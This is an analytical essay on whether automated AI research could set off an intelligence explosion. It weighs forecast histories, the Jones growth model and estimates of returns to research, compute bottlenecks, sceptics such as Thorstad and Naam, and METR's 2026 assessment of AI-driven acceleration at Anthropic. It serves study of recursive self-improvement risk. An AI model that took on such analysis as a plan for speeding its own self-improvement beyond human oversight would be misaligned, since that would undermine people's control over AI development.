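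They defended the curve itself and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if someone ever builds one, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. That is a sound reason to expect the curve to bend upwards before such an AI exists, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the model needed both to produce a date.

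### Later, then earlier again

The AI Futures Project has published the changes in its forecasts in unusual detail. The table gives median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. It draws on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for April 2026, on the shift reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
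| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo had not always expected AI so soon. In 2018 his published probabilities implied a median of around 2070. When Lifland gave his date of 2060, he was deliberately discounting short timelines because people who work on AI and its safety are more likely than others to hold them. This was a sensible correction for a selection effect, but by July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and he moved his date ten years closer.

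The dates then moved later during 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, notes that by January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had drifted towards its own later date of 2032 for superhuman coders, only to "snap back" in April. By then METR's horizons were doubling about every four months, and coding agents had become far more useful. One new model impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one.

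The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a multiplier that high had been below 4 per cent under even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace a company's entire research staff, in 2027. They put the chance of AI that could do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

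Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, so the reversals alone don't count against the team. But swings of two or three years within twelve months show that no one's median should reassure or alarm us much. Dates that keep receding are typical of false alarms. The machine Good predicted was no closer in 1970 than it had been in 1959, whereas Kokotajlo's date, despite the reversals, went from eight years away in 2021 to about three years away by April 2026.

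### Does skill at forecasting capability carry over?

A proponent can argue that the two kinds of forecast overlap. Good's forecast failed because nobody built a machine that could do the designer's work, and whether AI can do an AI researcher's work is a question about capability. People who have judged capability well are therefore the right people to ask about the step where the old forecasts failed. Many of the notable recent errors about capability were underestimates of progress, including some by people already more optimistic than the superforecasters. That weakens any inference from the optimism of the 1960s to a similar bias today.

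Sceptics can reply that the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation in the tournament between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so the best forecasters did not lean towards either side. This is imperfect evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the long-run risks were catastrophes and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. But it does not support the idea that good short-run judgement leads people to expect upheaval.

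Forecasters can often predict next year's exam scores by extending a trend, but to predict an explosion they have to say that the trend will steepen and keep steepening. Small errors matter far more in the second kind of forecast because, as Mowshowitz observes, slight changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly affect when things happen.

Many people who expect superintelligence late, including Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accept that AI may automate AI research. But they doubt that an automated researcher could quickly become better than experts at everything else, because that may require data from outside AI research that takes time to collect. Neither a forecaster's success in predicting progress in coding and mathematics nor METR's finding about Anthropic is evidence against this view.

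The AI Futures Project's record on acceleration supports the sceptic more than its record on capability does. In under a year, its estimates of how much AI was speeding up research went from far behind its April 2025 scenario to ahead of it, and its later model had almost ruled out the latest estimate. If that estimate is right, the scenario described the speed-up better than the more careful model that replaced it. That would encourage those who expect an explosion, but it would be weak evidence that the project can forecast acceleration well.

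A good record of forecasting AI capabilities should therefore raise our trust in someone's estimate of when AI will be able to do research, but raise our trust in their claims about what happens afterwards much less. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a far better test than any exam score. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a pause before then would leave it untested.

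## Does it matter that AI would replace the researchers?

The substitution argument is probably the best reason anyone has given for treating past false alarms as a poor guide to AI. Microscopes and programming languages speed up research, but each needs a person to use it, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate another scientist. The supply of people has therefore limited how much earlier tools could speed up discovery. A superhuman AI researcher would do the research itself and need only a computer to run on. The company that built it could make copies, and better software or more hardware would allow more of them.

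CSET reports that some observers compare using AI in research to switching from paper to digital spreadsheets. The comparison is fair while people still direct the work, because an accountant still has to operate the spreadsheet. The substitution argument is about what happens once AI can do the whole job.

According to Chan and colleagues, if AI systems became as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the chips it already has. Such companies now employ thousands. Even at the present pace of software improvement, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

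Chan and colleagues also suggest imagining the reverse case, in which AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a persuasive argument that losing researchers would slow progress, but a weaker one that adding them would speed it up, because extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work and compete for the same equipment.

### The research feedback model

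Most attempts to calculate the effect of automated research start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, its central equation is

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, usually measured by its efficiency. Software at level 2 needs half as many chips as software at level 1 to do the same work. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to extra effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52 per cent, not 100 per cent, because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort produces by about 24 per cent.

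With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows because E stays the same while A keeps rising. AI companies have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. E then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

with a different constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. When r is above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

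The table shows how many months each of the first five doublings of A takes in three cases. In all three, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | Fixed number of researchers, β = 0.4 | AI researchers, β = 0.4 | AI researchers, β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 15.8 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 20.9 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 27.6 | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 5th | 36.4 | 6.9 | 27.6 |

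With AI researchers and a β of 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. The time for all the doublings together, in years, is

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

A therefore goes through infinitely many doublings within about 7.7 times the first doubling period, so it has a finite-time singularity, as population did in von Foerster's equation.

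With a β of 0.9, r is about 0.67 and each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the last. AI has replaced every researcher in this case too, and the workforce still grows with each improvement, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster. So replacing the researchers is not enough to cause an explosion.

### What real limits do to endless doublings

People who use this model don't have to believe in infinite progress, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. In the accelerating case, the twentieth doubling would take about 26 days and the fifty-third about six and a half hours. But people or AI systems have to build each generation of software before it can help with the next. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but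 nobody knows how much progress they can make that way.

Ord shows that such delays can prevent a singularity, because infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, continuing to halve, add up to two years. If they instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they still shrink towards nothing, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains in each round. There is also no singularity if rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, which is far more realistic.

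A minimum delay does not prevent an explosion, though. Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, and found that A no longer reaches infinity in finite time. But if r is 1.5, the number of times A has doubled eventually grows by about half during each delay, so A still grows faster than any exponential.

Software efficiency must also have some limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a modelling study, assumes that software could become between 6 and 16 powers of ten more efficient after AI takes over AI research, or about 20 to 53 doublings. In the accelerating case, the first 20 doublings take 7.2 of the 7.7 years, so even the lowest limit in that range would end the explosion only after most of the acceleration had happened. But if software could improve only a hundredfold, it would reach its limit during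 the seventh doubling, when progress was a little over twice as fast as at the start. Forethought had to assume a range because nobody has measured how much room for improvement is left.

### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They first compared the number of published papers, as a measure of research effort, with improvements in software for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues put the resulting central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large enough that Ho and Whitfill could not rule out values below 1.

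Their other method used the staff and computing budget of one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that software became about three times as efficient each year, while the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 a year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing about two-thirds of the weight in research effort. If staff get the remaining third, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, and

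r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.96

which is just below the threshold.

Both measures of effort omit relevant research. Counting papers about language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision. A count of one company's staff also leaves out the academics whose work the company learned from. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

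A larger problem is that all the data come from a period when people did the research. Jones designed his model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automation could increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation cannot hold at every scale, because it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, when they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research away from steady growth and estimating the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration as work still to be done.

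Even an accurate value of r would not be enough to work out how fast an explosion would be, because the speed depends on λ minus β. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the central estimates behind Chan and colleagues' paper. This makes r about 1.39, slightly lower than in the accelerating case above, yet each doubling takes 24 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 4.2 periods in total. If λ were 0.6 and r the same, they would take about 9.1 periods. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They say that the data are too poor to estimate either exponent well, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

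This affects the best-known result in Chan and colleagues' paper. They calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but the year and a half also depends on exponents that nobody knows well.

Forethought gives each of the model's main parameters a wide range and runs the model many times. Li and colleagues show that even someone who knew the exponents exactly could miss the date by years. In their version, improvements arrive at random moments. If software initially improved at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the singularity would come after about 17 months. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months nine times out of ten. If each one is a tenfold leap,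 that range is 7 to 57 months. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that self-improvement would then make it many times more intelligent than people. Research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not avoid this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

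He is right about that, but the model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find through the exponent β. An explosion requires only that extra effort outweigh the extra difficulty. One of Thorstad's own examples shows that ideas can get much harder to find while this condition still holds. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the chip industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much research effort. That is 4.2 doublings of effort for 21.5 doublings of transistors over the 43 years, so r for chips was about 5.

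That is far above 1, yet progress in chips did not run away. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but they did not produce more engineers. In the model's terms, E did not rise in proportion to A. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if it did. If AI did all the work of improving chips, and each doubling of chip speed also doubled the speed of the AI, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, with a singularity after four years. Ord, who retells this, lists obstacles that Solomonoff's version omits, including the rising cost of each improvement and the time needed to manufacture new chips. But the history of chips shows that research productivity can fall while r is high, and that a high r does not produce runaway progress while research still depends on people.

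Thorstad makes a better argument in his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers suggested that more intelligent designers build proportionately better machines, and cited the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who invented "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. An explosion needs high returns to continue through many rounds of improvement.

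The same objection applies to the published estimates of r. The OpenAI data cover about three years and fewer than five doublings of software efficiency, while Forethought's range of possible improvement runs to 20 doublings or more. If β rises as efficiency improves, r could start above 1 and fall below it. Chan and colleagues accept that progress would accelerate only while r stayed above 1, and they have no evidence about how long it would.

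Thorstad also doubts that growth in computing power produces matching growth in intelligence. The most advanced chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting protein shapes, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. A proponent can reply that the model does not require AI to become more intelligent. If A measures efficiency, the number of AI researchers grows, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

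But running many copies of an AI system may not achieve much. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of the old language model GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. More copies of a system as good as an expert would be useful, but to far surpass human intelligence, as Good predicted, they would at some point have to produce a smarter system. Nobody has a good measure of how far research effort increases a system's intelligence, or of how much faster a smarter researcher works, so the reply does not resolve Thorstad's scepticism on this point.

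Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as overheating and transistors nearing the size of atoms, but these apply mostly to chips, and proponents now rely mainly on software. He suggests that software may be approaching its limits too, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software for language models gets about three times as efficient each year, which shows no sign of such a limit yet. Like Williams, Thorstad insists that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and estimates of r that range from below 1 to nearly 2 do not meet that standard.

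### Too few chips for the experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by running experiments, which need chips. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people had used, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, or less if they also ran on those chips.

Ho and Whitfill show how much limited computing power could matter. If research effort depends one-third on labour and two-thirds on computing power, doubling the AI workforce without adding chips raises effort by only about 26 per cent. The effective value of r is then a third of the original estimate, and central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.63. These are all below 1, so the loop slows down. This is a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion than the general point about diminishing returns, because it uses the proponents' own model and data.

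*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that is harsher still in the long run. If K is computing power and L is labour, then with equal weights

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input eventually limits total effort. Suppose ρ is −0.2, K and L both equal 1 today, and L then becomes unlimited. The L term falls to zero, and effort rises from 1 to (½)^(−5), or 32. An unlimited number of AI researchers, however capable, could therefore speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

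Even if a bottleneck capped the speedup at thirtyfold, a year's progress would take twelve days. That pace would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effort could rise no further. How much progress came before the slowdown would depend on β. Suppose the first doubling took a thirtieth of the usual time. If β is 0.4, ten doublings would take about as long as 1.6 doublings take today, which would be an explosion by most people's standards. If β is 0.9, ten doublings would take about as long as 20 do today, with a brief burst and then a slowdown.

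In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. The author found this compelling and concluded that ρ is probably above −0.2, but thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the best models' training runs, because a company can run only a few of those at once.

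The dispute is over whether small experiments reveal what works at large scale. Ho and Whitfill cite a study by Whitfill and Wu in which labour can substitute for computing power if small experiments are enough, but is nearly useless without more computing power if researchers need experiments at the scale of the best models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, but that doesn't show that they can find every important improvement that way.

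### Tasks that stay with people

Human researchers could also remain a bottleneck if AI took over most of their work but not all of it. Thorstad gives the arithmetic for any process made of several parts. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process can be at most ten times faster. If people keep half the work, it can be at most twice as fast.

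If people still had to do a tenth of the work, a year's progress could therefore still happen in about five weeks, the speed that Chan and colleagues describe as radical, but if they had to do half, nothing like an explosion could happen. So a sceptic has to show that people will keep a large share of the work, and naming one thing that AI does badly isn't enough. A proponent has to explain why the hard work left to people would shrink quickly, because each further speed-up makes that work a larger part of the total time.

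Chan and colleagues report that in a 2026 model by Davidson and others, an explosion could happen despite bottlenecks from tasks left to humans, if AI took over tasks fast enough in both software and hardware research. Nobody has data, however, on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how tightly they would limit the rest.

### Which link failed before?

Even if the substitution argument is sound, it distinguishes AI from past false alarms only if it bears on why those forecasts failed. If the student's late essays were all delayed because she was waiting for borrowed books, her flatmate should take into account that the new essay needs none, but should ignore her if she says only that its subject is more interesting, even if that is true.

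By this test, the substitution argument doesn't address the failed forecasts of Good, Simon and Minsky, who misjudged how soon anyone would build a machine with human abilities. Like Good's argument, it describes only what happens once such a machine exists. A proponent who wants to distinguish today's forecast from Good's needs evidence that AI systems can do much of a researcher's work now, or will soon.

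Hardly anyone who raised the alarms about jobs forecast a feedback loop, so the argument that AI would complete the loop by replacing researchers does not apply to them. But those alarms failed because machines took over only some tasks, and people moved to others that machines could not do. If the same thing happens in AI research, the remaining human tasks will limit the speed-up. This changes only when AI does nearly all of the research, and a company whose AI writes almost all its code may still be a long way from that.

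The argument is strongest against the population equation. That loop is similar to the research model, with the number of people in place of E. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years population growth was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. The loop broke when people grew richer and had fewer children, so that E stopped rising with A. Thorstad uses this history to warn that rapid growth often levels off. But a company can run more copies of an AI system without anyone having children, so AI that could do research would replace the link that failed.

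This answers the population case but doesn't prove that the new feedback loop would last. A shortage of chips for experiments might break it this time. Human choice might also break it, as it did before, because companies and governments decide what AI systems work on. Li and colleagues calculate, with an r of about 1.39, that growth would be exponential rather than faster if people moved a growing share of AI labour away from improving AI, reaching 47 per cent by the time software was ten times better than today and 85 per cent by the time it was a thousand times better. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity. The basic research model, like von Foerster's equation, has no term for such choices.

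### Hanson's warning about exceptions

In 2008 Hanson wrote that, in response to his estimate of the next jump in growth, we should "expect to hear excuses why the next singularity is also an exception", a line Yudkowsky quotes in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson thought that people like to reason from the details of a case because it shows off what they know, and that they then justify this by calling the case exceptional. His example was the dotcom boom, when people claimed that the old rules of business no longer applied.

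The warning is a good one, but it can't show that any particular reason for expecting an exception is bad. During the dotcom boom, the internet was new and did change how companies reached their customers. But companies still had to earn more than they spent, and many didn't. An investor who asked what the internet changed would have done better than one who believed in exceptions or dismissed them all.

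The substitution argument also wasn't made up to explain away a failure, as excuses often are. Good's version is from 1965, before any of his dates had passed, and Jones did not design his model for AI. Hanson's own forecast of a jump in growth relies on substitution too.

One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Hanson had predicted such arguments would be weak but had not refused to listen to them. This suggests that it is reasonable to hear out the substitution argument and then ask what result would count against it.

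Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could produce such a result. AI companies could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much the smaller budgets slowed them down, or test how often improvements found in small models also work in large ones. If progress fell almost in proportion to the budget, an AI workforce that grew faster than its supply of chips would achieve little, and proponents would have to give up the idea that software alone can sustain an explosion.

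*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about learning from experiments in the next year or two. Today's AI systems probably cannot do every part of AI research, so adding more of them will bring diminishing returns, even if later systems that can do every part would set off an explosion. Proponents could then dismiss any disappointing result as premature, which is the kind of excuse Hanson had in mind. Experiments that randomly assign computing budgets largely avoid this problem, because they can use human researchers.

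## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Nobody could measure how Good's machine would affect research, because it did not exist. AI companies now use AI systems in their own research every day, and outsiders have begun to check whether that research has sped up. A direct measurement should count for more than an analogy with forecasts from the 1960s, as long as it measures the right thing.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training.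 The data covered both released and unreleased models, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

### Twice the earlier pace

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure depends on which models and methods are used. The table includes an estimate from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that excludes the newest internal models.

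| Way of measuring | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The figure is lower with all developers included, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

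METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. In late 2025, other causes probably played a larger part. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project adopted when it brought its forecasts forward.

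Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld the evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may be less decisive than readers imagine.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

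AI capabilities improve because companies use more computing power for training and researchers develop better software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, and the supply of chips follows its old trend, then the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

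Cotra is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI, and so assumes that software is improving two to three times as fast as before. Squaring those figures gives a labour speed-up of about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic staff informally report.

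The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If half the old progress came from software, an overall pace 1.3 times the old one would require only about 2.6 times as much labour, while a pace 3 times the old one would require 25 times as much. These figures don't allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

The supply of chips may also have changed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic tripled that supply relative to its old trend, labour in Cotra's example would need to rise only threefold, not ninefold. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such an increase puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The extra chips would still be partly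 an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have bought them because its AI had made researchers more productive. But buying chips takes money and time, so a feedback loop that needs them is slower than one that runs on software alone.

### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes the company's own use of AI. Until June, coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) worked fewer total hours across the research organisation than people did. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

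The same account shows that the agents still rely on people. Their success rate rose from January to July, but in the last six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks. It says it has met its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

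Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work, but it says of recursive self-improvement that "We are not there yet" and does not consider it inevitable. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

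Both companies have a financial interest in the subject, because they raise money from people who expect AI to become far more powerful. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic but did receive free use of the company's models.

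Anthropic may have had a motive to exaggerate, but it also had a reason to keep its estimate below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

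According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain its result. The companies' counts of code and agent hours are weaker evidence. They show that researchers use AI heavily, which could be true even if AI speeds up their work only a little.

### A speed-up that runs out and one that sustains itself

An intelligence explosion requires faster progress to produce still faster progress, so a new tool can speed up research without starting one. If a better coding program made every researcher twice as productive but had no further effect, progress would speed up once, then continue at the new pace or slow again as ideas got harder to find.

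One simple way to express the difference is by how much further improvement each improvement produces. If people improve an AI system by 10 points on some scale, the better system helps with research, which adds a few more points, and those points help in turn. The strength of this loop is the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's.

| Strength | 1st round | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total after all rounds |
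| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | No limit |

If the strength is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the rounds add up to 10 ÷ (1 − strength). If people keep supplying new improvements at a steady rate, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress but doesn't raise it further. If the strength is above 1, each round is larger than the last, even without more help from people.

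We can't tell from a doubling which kind of loop we are in, because a loop with a strength of 0.5 levels off at that point and a loop with a strength of 1.2 passes through it.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is normally enthusiastic about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he argues that, on the best current data, this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

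His estimate uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers co-wrote (METR, 2026), so the sceptic and the evaluators use related tools. The paper describes each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if better technology raises its own growth rate while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Studies of past software progress suggest that this does not happen unless AI contributes to the research, which adds another loop.

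In its simplest form, the loop's strength is how much research effort increases when AI gets 1 per cent better, multiplied by how much AI improves when cumulative research effort increases by 1 per cent. The second quantity is r, the returns to research effort. The threshold for the loop's strength is 1, so Naam's "5 to 10 times stronger" implies that today's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. If r is about 1, doubling the efficiency of AI software would currently increase research effort by only about 7 to 15 per cent.

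Naam supports the estimate by using the Epoch index and METR's time horizons to compare measured progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*, and by arguing that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. He also reads OpenAI's figures as a sign that the feedback loop is weak. This reading has some merit, because if agents work three times as many hours as people and models improve only a little faster, those hours can't be adding much. But an hour of an agent's running time may be worth far less than an hour of a researcher's, and Li and colleagues caution that the OpenAI figures measure neither effective research labour nor r.

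The weakest assumption in Naam's estimate is that data from a period when people do essential parts of the work can show how strong the loop would be without them. While people are needed at many steps, better AI adds little to total effort. Once AI can do every step, effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, so the first link becomes 1 and the strength of the loop equals r. A shortage of chips for experiments could still weaken the loop, but Ho and Whitfill's figures that account for the shortage, 0.4 to 0.63, would leave it only 1.6 to 2.5 times too weak. Naam's estimate is therefore a better guide to the present loop than to the fully autonomous one he set out to judge. He says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

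### Does METR's finding change the calculation?

Naam argued partly from the absence of any signs of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, largely because of AI. That is more than a weak feedback loop should produce, though it is not runaway acceleration. A loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the long-run pace by only 11 to 25 per cent.

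The formula for the total can also be used to find the strength of the loop. If AI has multiplied the pace by some factor, the strength is 1 − (1 ÷ factor). The table applies this to METR's main estimate, to the lower and higher figures that would not surprise METR, and to a case in which AI caused only half of the acceleration, the most that Tadepalli's analysis would allow.

| Overall pace | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Factor due to AI | Implied strength | Times stronger it must be |
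| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

On METR's main figures, the feedback loop would still need to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with Naam's range of 5 to 10 times. Naam's range fits only the low end of METR's.

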